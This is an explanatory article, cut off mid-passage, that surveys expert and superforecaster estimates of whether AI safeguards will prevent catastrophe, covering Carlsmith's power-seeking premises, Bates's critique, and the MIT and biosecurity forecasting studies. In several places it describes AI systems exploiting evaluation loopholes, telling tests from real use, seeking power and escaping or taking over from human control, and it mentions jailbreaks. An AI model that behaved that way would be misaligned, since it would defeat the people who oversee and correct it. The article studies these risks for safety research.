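# Expert forecasts of whether AI safety safeguards will be adequate under different development timelines

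## What does it mean to forecast that safeguards will be adequate?

A forecast of safeguard adequacy is an estimate, usually a probability, of whether the measures meant to keep advanced AI from causing severe harm will succeed. Advanced AI here means general-purpose systems, each able to write software, answer medical questions and plan experiments. Many writers use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for a system that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people do. AI researchers, policy specialists and generalist forecasters have estimated the chance of a disaster from such systems, and their estimates differ enormously. Some of the variation reflects disagreement about the technology, but much of it arises because people answer different questions, with different assumptions about when advanced AI will arrive, how quickly it will improve afterwards and how hard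 its developers will compete.

### Safeguards and adequacy

Safeguards are the technical and organisational measures meant to keep an AI system from causing severe harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the safeguards that Google DeepMind uses or is developing, and sorts them by threat. Against misuse, where a person deliberately uses the system to cause harm, a developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor how customers use it, restrict its riskiest abilities to vetted users and protect the model's files from theft. Against misalignment, where the system itself knowingly acts against its developer's intent, DeepMind plans two measures. The first is to try to train the model to have the right aims, with other AI systems helping people to judge its work. The second, in case that fails, is to treat the model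 as an untrusted insider, using monitoring and access limits to restrict the damage it can do.

Safeguards are adequate if they are good enough that a specified catastrophe does not happen in a specified period. The catastrophe and the period vary by source. This definition judges safeguards by outcomes, whereas safety engineers usually judge them by a safety case, which is a documented argument, open to outside review, that a system's risk is below a stated limit. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* gives an example of such a limit: an AI system must not add more than a certain number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage. It recommends that companies rely mainly on limits to a system's capabilities for now, because risk is harder to estimate reliably.

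A developer that runs a 10% risk of disaster and happens to avoid one had adequate safeguards by the outcome test, but terrible ones by the standards of most safety-critical industries. The US aviation regulator, for example, allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* compares that figure with its own proposals for AI. Most forecasts concern outcomes, so a forecaster's probability of "no catastrophe" includes futures in which developers were lucky and futures in which AI never became dangerous enough to test the safeguards.

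### How safeguards could fall short

The most direct way safeguards can be inadequate is by not working. Supervising a system that is more capable than its supervisor is difficult, and Shah and colleagues expect it to get harder as the gap in capability widens. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testing could miss a dangerous ability before release. Experts can carefully attack a system to measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but nobody yet has a good way to turn that measurement into an overall level of risk.

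Safeguards that would work could also arrive too late. DeepMind's researchers had to choose between methods that might offer strong theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time, and rougher, more experimental methods that are available sooner. They thought it plausible that powerful AI would exist by 2030, so they favoured measures that a developer could add to current training methods at short notice.

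A third possibility is that the safeguards exist and work, but their overhead is too high for developers to use them. Safety overhead, which many authors call the alignment tax or safety tax, is the extra compute or time that safety requires, or the performance that a system loses. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, study and run AI models. Developers would have no reason to skip safeguards that had no overhead, and a safe system would be useless if the overhead took away all its performance. Most researchers expect something in between, such as an AI design that is easier to monitor but less efficient, or a second AI system that checks everything the first one does.

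Finally, developers could drop safeguards under competitive pressure. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 AI experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They point out that a developer who slows down for safety bears the competitive disadvantage alone, while the benefits go to society at large. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models. Most such risk management remains voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have started to write parts of it into law.

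A single probability of failure covers both technical failures and failures caused by company decisions, but forecasting them requires different kinds of knowledge. A machine learning researcher may have a good sense of whether monitoring works but no special insight into what a company's board will do when a rival is two months behind.

### Three clocks

"Timelines" in discussions of AI can refer to any of three lengths of time.

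The first is the arrival date. Strictly, a timeline is the date by which someone expects AI to reach a stated level of capability, and the date depends heavily on the level chosen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047. For the full automation of labour, the median date was 2116. The paper also distinguishes when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely used and when it visibly changes society. The first of these is often the relevant one for safety, since a system can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has used it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, therefore uses a milestone inside companies called Automated Coder, the point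 at which a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. In August 2026, the group's members had median dates for this milestone ranging from 2027 to 2030.

The takeoff period is the time between AI that automates much of AI research and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. AI systems would do much of the research during this period, so people might have only weeks to notice a problem that would once have taken a year to develop. The AI Futures Project measures from the Automated Coder milestone and uses 1.5 years at full speed as a worked example. Others define takeoff differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures from human-level AI to superintelligence. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic output, and calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one. A takeoff could be fast by Bostrom's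 measure and still not show up in economic statistics if the progress happens inside laboratories.

Lead time is how long the leading developer or country could halt AI development before its closest rival caught up. It can differ from how far behind the rival is today. The AI Futures Project estimates that American AI is about four to eight months ahead of Chinese AI in raw capability, but that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the US halted. Catching up would take longer than the current gap because much Chinese progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, and a halt would cut off both sources. The one-year figure is the relevant one for safeguards because the leader could spend that time on them without losing its position.

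The arrival date of advanced AI, the speed of its later improvement, and the size of a country's lead can change separately. Advanced AI could arrive in 2027 and then improve slowly, or arrive in 2045 and become vastly superhuman within months. In either case, a country might have a comfortable lead or none. A policy can also affect the three unequally. The AI Futures Project expects that a slowdown imposed before the Automated Coder milestone would mostly delay the arrival date and do less to lengthen the takeoff. Such a slowdown might also shorten the American lead, unless companies used the extra months to make their models harder to steal. So when a survey asks experts to assume "AGI by 2030", they have to guess the takeoff speed and the lead, and most surveys do not record those guesses.

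### What forecasters measure in place of adequacy

Few researchers ask directly whether safeguards will be adequate. Most ask about an event or a change in risk, and the reader has to work out how closely that corresponds to adequacy.

Human extinction is the strictest outcome used in these forecasts. Saeri and colleagues report that participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting exercise, put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at roughly 3%. That estimate is a poor guide to the chance that safeguards fail, because a failure could kill a billion people without causing extinction.

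AI takeover is an irreversible loss of human control to AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The term covers futures in which people survive but no longer decide anything important, and it excludes misuse by people. It is hard to say when a takeover has happened because, as the AI Futures Project notes, it would probably proceed in steps, each giving the AI a little more power. An early marker might be that a company's chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre. A late one might be that more than a billion people are dead, though governments may have lost the power to intervene long before then. Two forecasters using different markers could give different probabilities of takeover even if they expected the same events.

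Other researchers set a size of harm and ask how likely AI is to exceed it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population, and also a smaller harm event. Saeri and colleagues set a much lower threshold of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. Their experts gave each of 24 AI risks more than a 5% chance of exceeding that threshold by 2030. Earlier tournaments used a threshold of about 800 million deaths and produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same date. Saeri and colleagues attribute the gap to their more lenient definition, which must explain much of it, though the respondents also differed. The 24 risks also include unemployment and environmental harm, which model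 testing would not prevent.

The remaining approach is to ask forecasters for the risk with and without mitigations and compare the answers. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert's baseline was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities, and fell back to 0.4% if there were also safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material. This comparison addresses whether safeguards work more directly than a forecast of any of the single events does. But the 0.4%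 applies only if companies and governments adopt the measures, and the drop cannot be credited to AI safeguards alone because DNA screening is not a safeguard on an AI system.

### Conditional forecasts

The 1.5% and the 0.4% are conditional forecasts: probabilities of an event on the assumption that something else is true. The rule of total probability joins them to an overall number:

P(failure) = sum over scenarios of P(scenario) × P(failure given scenario)

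The scenarios must not overlap, and between them they must cover every possibility.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a takeoff is certain to happen and could be short (less than a year) or long (a year or more). A forecaster thinks the short takeoff is 40% likely and the long one 60% likely. She puts the chance that safeguards fail at 30% in a short takeoff and 10% in a long one. Her overall probability of failure is (40% × 30%) + (60% × 10%) = 18%.

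Suppose a colleague accepts both of her conditional forecasts but thinks a short takeoff is 80% likely. His overall chance of failure is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.26, or 26%. The two agree about safeguards and disagree only about the speed of AI progress, but nobody could tell that from the 18% and the 26%. Matching overall forecasts can also be misleading. A third forecaster who shares her 40–60 split, but puts the chance of failure at 15% in a short takeoff and 20% in a long one, also arrives at 18% but believes the long takeoff is more dangerous.

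Conditional forecasts can help officials judge whether a given policy would change the chance of some event, a practical advantage that Sarma and colleagues stress. Officials can learn little about that from a bare 20% estimate. A conditional forecast can also still be right when experts misjudge the scenario it depends on. The median respondent in the biosecurity study thought that language models would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but when the researchers checked, models had already done it. That error undermined confidence in the experts' sense of timing, but it didn't invalidate their conditional forecast, and it made that forecast more urgent.

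A conditional forecast describes the futures in which its assumption holds, and those futures may also differ in other ways. Short takeoffs might be more common when companies are racing, for instance. In that case, the gap between 30% and 10% in the example would be partly due to racing, and a government that lengthened the takeoff without reducing the racing would gain less than 20 percentage points. Some authors also divide the period into months and use a hazard rate, the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given month if it has not happened yet.

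### How researchers collect the numbers

Elicitation is a structured procedure for getting people to state their beliefs as numbers. The simplest format is a one-off survey, in which researchers ask a large group the same questions. It shows how widely opinion varies in a field, but respondents never hear objections to their answers.

A Delphi study repeats the same questions over several anonymous rounds and shows participants the group's answers between rounds. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025, in which experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, read each other's anonymous reasons and could then revise their answers. Anonymity limits the influence of well-known participants, and the feedback helps people notice when they have misread a definition.

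A standing panel surveys the same groups repeatedly, so researchers can check early answers against events. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys experts, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists chosen for their record of accurate short-range predictions) every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a wave in which the median expert expected the best AI accuracy on a hard programming test to reach 33% by the end of 2030. A model reached that score on one set of the problems almost as soon as the survey closed.

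Participants in a forecasting tournament compete on accuracy and often argue with one another. Superforecasters and subject experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament debated for months and still disagreed substantially about AI.

The last format is one researcher's published estimate. The researcher can explain their assumptions in far more detail than any questionnaire allows, and readers can follow the reasoning step by step, but the estimate is still one person's judgement.

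## Can the question be broken into smaller ones that are easier to answer?

Forecasters can split the failure of safeguards into a chain of steps, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the results. The fullest early attempt was *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Carlsmith (2021) wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He estimated the chance that an AI takeover will have destroyed most of the future's potential value by 2070. By this measure, safeguards are adequate if no such takeover happens by then.

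### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems. An APS system beats the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It also makes and carries out plans, and understands what it could gain from having power over people. Such a system might seek power even if nobody wanted it to, because power is useful for almost any goal.

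| Premise | What it states, if all the earlier premises are true | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | By 2070, developers can build APS systems at a cost they can afford | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | Developers have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
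| Harmful power-seeking | Some APS systems in use do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | This loss of power destroys most of the future's potential value | 95% | 5.1% |

Feasibility is a forecast of timelines, and Incentives is mostly a forecast of demand. The 20% chance that Incentives is false comes from the possibility that planning and strategic awareness turn out not to be very useful.

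Alignment difficulty is the premise most directly about safeguards. Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a useful system with no tendency to seek power, because developers select systems for how they behave and do not directly control or understand their aims. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it encounters, under whatever monitoring and restrictions its developer imposes, and he thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. He also noted that 50 years is a long time to make progress. Anyone who expects APS systems this decade can't count on that much time, and should probably put the probability of this premise above his 40%.

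The harmful power-seeking premise depends on both safeguards and competition. Carlsmith expected smaller failures to give people some warning, and companies have strong reason to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. But he also expected the less responsible developers to use risky systems anyway, and the others to feel pressure to follow. The disempowerment premise is about whether people can correct the problem after it has done serious damage. Competition also matters here because a developer that puts a lot of its resources into safety has weaker systems to fight back with. He thought recovery was more plausible if the takeoff was slow. The catastrophe premise is largely a moral judgement about a future that AI systems control, and it depends little on safeguards or competition.

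His 95% chance of no catastrophe includes 48 percentage points from futures in which APS systems are infeasible or developers have no strong incentive to build them. In the other 52% of futures, the chance of catastrophe is about 10%, which better reflects his confidence in safeguards.

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% without publishing new figures for the premises. Certainty about feasibility would have raised the product to only about 8%, so he had presumably become more pessimistic about at least one later premise as well. Even before this revision, his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. When he put low-end and high-end values into every premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

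### What other forecasters said about the same premises

Open Philanthropy asked for outside reviews of the report, and twelve reviewers, including philosophers, AI safety researchers and an academic computer scientist, gave their own probabilities. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters about the same premises. They first answered alone, then challenged each other on a shared platform, and settled on final answers in May 2023. The table gives the median of those final answers.

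| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Twelve reviewers, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 80% | 10% to over 99% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 20% to 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 0.1% to 80% |
| Harmful power-seeking | 65% | 25% | 10% to 95% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | under 1% to 95% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | under 0.1% to 98% |
| Overall | 5% | 1% | 0.00002% to over 77% |

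The median of the reviewers' overall estimates is about 3%, but it is a poor summary of the group because the highest estimate is almost four million times the lowest. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest, mainly because he put alignment difficulty at 0.1% and disempowerment at 0.5%. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares gave the highest, after combining the six premises into three and assigning them 85%, 95% and 95%. Some of the spread comes from the wording. For example, the reviewer who gave the catastrophe premise less than 0.1% may have misread it.

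Superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the technical problem, and thought aligned systems would probably be much harder to build than misaligned ones. But they were far more optimistic about what would happen if developers failed to solve it, because they expected people to catch the failures before they grew. Their overall forecast of 1% also depends on the 2070 deadline. When Good Judgment asked about a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming that AGI arrived by 2070, the superforecasters said 6%.

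Their answers changed Carlsmith's views only a little. He found few of their written arguments persuasive, and he wasn't sure how much weight to give a good record on short-range forecasts when the question was about 2070. He also saw the catastrophe premise, where they differed from him by 55 percentage points, as closer to ethics than to forecasting.

### What the breakdown is good for

Breaking the question down is useful mainly because it shows where people disagree. The philosopher David Wallace put the overall risk at 2%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%. Wallace's estimate is lower because he gave APS systems only a 10% chance of becoming feasible by 2070. If they do become feasible, his other answers imply about a 17% chance of catastrophe, compared with Carlsmith's 8%.

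Breaking the question down also lets people answer the parts they know about and use others' estimates for the rest. Carlsmith hardly discusses feasibility in his report, for example, and he invites readers with different timelines to substitute their own figure for it.

### Does multiplying push the answer too low?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the most common objection the "multiple stage fallacy". Suppose a forecaster dislikes sounding overconfident and never gives any step more than 90%. If she splits a disaster into six steps, her answer can't exceed 53%, and if she splits the same disaster into twelve, it can't exceed 28%. The number of steps is also a matter of taste. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) breaks much the same argument into four.

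People also struggle to imagine that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate a later one. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless about AI, and that three things must go wrong for a disaster to occur. Each has an 80% chance in a careless world and a 20% chance in a careful one. A forecaster who doesn't know which world she is in, judging each step on its own, would give each 50%, and multiplying gives 12.5%. But the true chance of all three is half of 80% cubed plus half of 20% cubed, which is 26%. Each step that goes wrong is evidence that the world is careless, so she should have multiplied 50%, 68% and 76%.

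Forecasters can easily judge Carlsmith's later premises without taking the earlier ones into account. If companies have already released AI systems that did a trillion dollars of damage, then warnings and regulators have failed to prevent it. A forecaster who still has today's institutions in mind will be too hopeful about whether that world can recover.

The chain also leaves out some routes to disaster. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong commercial incentive, or release one by accident. Systems that don't meet the APS definition might still seek power. Carlsmith therefore accepts that multiplying his probabilities gives a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two. His estimate doesn't cover misuse by people.

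In his defence, he points out that some events have many preconditions, and that a forecaster who answers the whole question at once can also go wrong by overlooking how many there are. He tried to check for bias by redoing the calculation with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and then by rewording the premises so that each described things going well. He got about 5% each time. But he admits that he had grown used to thinking in terms of the six premises, so the agreement is weak evidence that the method is sound.

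Comparing people's step-by-step answers with their direct ones would be more informative. The reviewer Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who raised the multiple stage worry, gave six answers that multiply to 44% and an overall estimate of 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate of 1%. The superforecasters' gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because multiplying medians isn't the same as taking the median of everyone's products. For the twelve reviewers, the difference goes the other way, with medians that multiply to about 9%, three times their median overall estimate.

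### Bates's argument that the typical risk is low

Alex Bates, a health economist, thinks people who multiply the probabilities of several steps tend to get too high a number. He wrote *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* for a 2022 contest in which the Future Fund, a charitable fund, invited essays that might change its mind about AI. The fund estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe if AGI is developed. To fit Carlsmith's premises to that question, Bates assumed that AGI arrives, removed the 2070 deadline and added a step to exclude deliberate misuse. He then surveyed 42 readers of online forums with an interest in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The average answers for the six steps multiply to 18.7% for the whole group and 29.6% for those 14. More than half of that gap comes from the disempowerment step, which the 14 put at 76% and the whole group at 57%.

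Bates's argument concerns how unsure people are about each step. Suppose a disaster needs three steps, and a forecaster thinks that the probability of each is either 99% or 1%, with even odds between the two. On average each step is 50% likely, so the average risk is 12.5%. But there are eight equally likely combinations:

- In one, all three steps are at 99% and the risk is 97%.
- In three, a single step is at 1% and the risk is about 1%.
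- In the other four, two or more steps are at 1% and the risk is 0.01% or less.

The risk is below 1% in seven cases out of eight, and the eighth accounts for almost all of the 12.5% average. One low probability anywhere in the chain makes the whole product low, and high probabilities elsewhere can't offset it because no probability exceeds 100%.

To apply this to his survey, Bates built 5,000 artificial forecasts by picking one respondent's answer at random for each step. He borrowed the technique from a paper on why people have seen no sign of aliens. The risk was below 3% in just over half of the artificial forecasts and at least 50% in around 5% of them. His headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, a kind of average that is very sensitive to answers near 0% or 100%.

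The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% overstates the effect of accounting for uncertainty. Bates got 18.7% by averaging the answers to each step with the geometric mean of the odds. With ordinary averages, the steps multiply to 9.7%, which is also the ordinary mean of his 5,000 forecasts. So the change in averaging method alone removes about half of the original 18.7%.

The right figure to quote may not be 1.6%. By the rule of total probability, someone who is unsure how large a risk is should use the mean. The forecaster in the three-step example should therefore say 12.5%, even though the risk is probably far smaller, just as someone who knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which, should put the chance of heads at 50%. (How to average the forecasts of *different* people is a separate problem.) Bates's practical advice still holds. If the risk is probably either tiny or enormous,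 it is worth spending a lot of money to find out which, and a plan designed for a middling risk may suit neither case.

The assumption that the steps are independent is harder to defend. Bates picks each answer from a random respondent, which discards any tendency for the same person to be optimistic or pessimistic throughout. In the three-step example, if the steps rise and fall together, so that all are at 99% or all are at 1%, the mean risk rises from 12.5% to about 49%, although the geometric mean stays at about 0.1%. Bates concedes that his method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". One of his examples is that AGI might be a simulated human brain, which could make it both easier to build and easier to align.

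After readers challenged him, Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers together, which leaves the correlations between them in place. The geometric figure rose only from 1.6% to 2.3%, but the mean rose from 9.7% to 17.3%. That is slightly above the Future Fund's starting point, so anyone who uses the mean has little reason to revise the fund's estimate downwards. Bates also tried discarding the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each question, which raised the geometric figure to about 7%. His result therefore depends heavily on a few very low answers.

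The same calculation supports the worry about long chains. When Bates asked his respondents for the overall risk directly, their average answer was 23.2%. Multiplying each respondent's six step-by-step answers and averaging the results in the same way gives 2.3%. A few people skipped questions, which makes the comparison less exact, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap. Either the direct answers were much too high or the step-by-step answers were much too low, and we can't tell which from the survey.

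### Safety plans are chains too

Soares thought Carlsmith had the chain backwards, because survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many things to go right. The forecaster Eli Lifland made a similar complaint in his review. He argued that people will be safe only once they reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely, and that a list of ways to avoid one disaster hides how much is needed to reach that state.

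For a safety plan to succeed, the safeguards must work, be ready in time, cost little enough for developers to use, and stay in place when a rival is close behind. Suppose a forecaster gives each of these conditions a 90% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold. The plan then has a 66% chance of success and a 34% chance of failure. The same forecaster might also accept the probabilities Carlsmith gives his premises and conclude that the risk is 5%.

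All the biases now work in the opposite direction. The plan looks worse than it is if forecasters are reluctant to say 99%, or if they fail to notice that a developer careful enough to meet one condition will probably meet the others.

A plan also has to work more than once. Bates notes that his model covers only one AGI, and that containing it doesn't mean containing the next. If each new system has a 2% chance of escaping control, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one escape among twenty systems is 33%. That chance would be lower if the systems shared strengths and weaknesses, and would be 2% if either all of them escaped or none did.

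The two kinds of chain differ mainly in what follows when one step fails. A single false premise in Carlsmith's chain means there is no catastrophe, while a single unmet condition in the safety plan counts as a failure. Neither is realistic, since developers can have a second line of defence, as Google DeepMind intends to, and society may recover from a failure that gets past both defences. A forecaster who starts from the safety plan must therefore also estimate the chance that a failed plan ends in catastrophe.

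Carlsmith's probabilities for his last three premises multiply to about 25%, which is the chance of catastrophe if aligned systems are much harder to build. For the invented plan, which has a 34% chance of failure, that gives a risk of between 8% and 9%, close to the 10% he would give if APS systems were feasible and in demand. The superforecasters' medians for the same three premises multiply to 0.5%. Soares's figure for roughly the same part of the argument is 95%. The superforecasters and Soares disagree far more about whether people could recover if alignment was difficult than about whether it will be difficult, which the superforecasters put at 58% and Soares at 95%.

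## How much do experts expect safeguards to lower the risk?

Carlsmith's premises show where forecasters disagree, but none of them isolates the effect of safeguards. Researchers can come closer by asking the same people to estimate the risk with and without extra safeguards. Whether a person's two estimates are high or low, the proportional gap between them shows how much that person expects the safeguards to reduce the risk. An MIT-led study asked for such estimates for many AI risks without specifying the safeguards, while the Forecasting Research Institute named the safeguards and asked about a single kind of disaster.

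### The MIT study of 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study, published in June 2026, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of experts who rated each risk ranges from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems that nobody can interpret.

A catastrophe in this study is the top level of a five-level scale of harm, and a risk can reach that level in any of ten ways. Besides a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, these include a collapse of infrastructure across several countries and the end of democracy worldwide. The experts estimated the chance that each risk would reach this level by September 2030 in two scenarios:

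- **Business as usual:** organisations and governments continue their existing practices but "do not implement additional AI-specific risk mitigations".
- **Pragmatic mitigations:** they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI".

Business as usual includes the testing, monitoring and refusal training that companies already do, so the comparison measures the effect of further safeguards. It doesn't estimate how dangerous AI would be with no safeguards.

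Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%) and centralisation of power (11%). "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" is broader and includes harm from AI systems that can deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident.

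The table gives the change for five risks and the proportional reduction, calculated from the study's averages. The mitigated figures are rounded to whole percentages, so the reductions could be off by a few points.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
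| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

Safeguards on AI systems apply most directly to three risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and misalignment. The experts expected further mitigations to remove a little under half of each risk. For dangerous capabilities, that raises the chance of reaching September 2030 without a catastrophe from 78.5% to 88%. Saeri and colleagues note that many official risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable.

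The largest reduction in the table is for competitive dynamics, the risk that developers or countries race each other and release unsafe systems. But the scenario partly assumes this result, because in it companies and governments are making sensible efforts on safety, so competition hasn't stopped them.

The experts' written comments help explain why some of their risk estimates stay high. One argued that dangerous capabilities are hard to predict and control because they emerge as developers scale up their systems. Another thought power would stay concentrated because the companies building AI are also the best placed to profit from it. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a website about the study, suggests that guardrails on AI models alone may not solve economic problems like this, which may also need competition policy and labour protections. A high risk estimate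 for unemployment or the centralisation of power is therefore weak evidence that technical safeguards will fail.

### What the MIT figures can't show

Saeri and colleagues didn't tell the experts which mitigations to assume. They kept the description short because they worried that a specific budget, such as a share of GDP, would anchor the experts on a number whose practical meaning they couldn't judge. The researchers accept that different experts may have imagined different policies, and the experts' comments show that they did. One expert, writing about discrimination, had in mind bias audits, more diverse training data and human oversight. Another, writing about toxic content, listed stronger safety filters, labels on synthetic media and pressure from advertisers. Because the researchers didn't ask which measures would work, the reductions the experts forecast can't be credited to any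 particular safeguard.

The reductions are also suspiciously similar across risks. On the scale from 1 to 5, average severity fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points for all 24 risks. Measures against bioweapons have almost nothing in common with measures against job losses, so I would expect their effects to differ more.

 Many respondents may have applied a general discount for effort without working through specific measures.

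Averages can hide disagreement among the experts. If eight experts out of ten say 2% and the other two say 52%, the average is 12%, although nobody gave an answer close to that. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. The averages and the reductions may therefore depend heavily on the most pessimistic respondents. Experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk, and who rate only the risks they specialise in, may also be more worried than their colleagues.

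The study also doesn't give an overall chance that safeguards will be adequate. If each of the 24 risks had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71%. If the risks overlapped completely, so that a single disaster counted under all of them, the overall chance would be no higher than that of the most likely risk, which is 12% with mitigations. Saeri and colleagues think catastrophes from different risks are probably correlated, but they didn't ask anyone for an overall estimate.

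### The biosecurity study

The Forecasting Research Institute avoided much of this vagueness by asking about a single event, a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. Most of its 46 experts had doctorates, and 27 of them reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities. The researchers described thirteen capabilities. One that raised the forecast to 1.5% was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong.

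To find out what safeguards would achieve, the researchers used a different scenario, in which AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, as the study's summary memo is titled, gives these medians:

| Scenario | Annual risk in 2028 | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 1 in 330 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% | 1 in 80 |
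| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 1 in 250 |

The 0.4% therefore has to be compared with 1.25%, although the study's abstract puts it close to the 1.5% from the virology test. The safeguards combined rules for AI companies with rules for companies that make DNA and RNA to order:

- AI companies must keep their most advanced models proprietary. If a company publishes a model's weights, the files that make it run, other people can remove its safeguards.
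- AI companies must also take measures against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse.
- Major economies must require DNA and RNA companies to check who their customers are and screen orders for suspicious sequences.

Together, these measures reduce the total risk by 68%, from 1.25% to 0.4%. The experts put the risk at 0.3% without the new AI capability, so the capability adds 0.95 percentage points. The safeguards cut that increase to 0.1 points, a reduction of 89%.

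The 89% may overstate the effect of the AI safeguards, because screening DNA orders would also stop some attackers who never use AI. If screening lowered the risk from other sources from 0.3% to 0.2%, AI would account for 0.2 percentage points of the remaining 0.4% risk, and the safeguards would have removed 79% of the risk that AI added. Both percentages are also based on differences between group medians, so the reduction forecast by a typical expert could be larger or smaller.

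Even 79% is much more than the reduction of a little under half in the MIT study. Differences between the questions could explain the gap. The biosecurity experts assumed that specific measures were in force, some of them required by law, while the MIT experts assumed only that people were making efforts. An attacker who needs made-to-order DNA also has to get past a small number of companies, and AI misalignment has no similar bottleneck. The biosecurity result is therefore better evidence about those particular safeguards than about AI safeguards in general.

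### Where experts and superforecasters differed

The generalist forecasters gave answers similar to the experts'. Both groups thought that new AI capabilities would raise the risk and that the safeguards would remove much of the increase. By contrast, Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than biorisk experts did. The exception was natural pathogens, for which the superforecasters' median was slightly higher, at 1% against 0.85%. The two groups may have agreed more on the 2028 question because it concerned a much smaller disaster in the near future.

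A later experiment did separate the groups. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from summer 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

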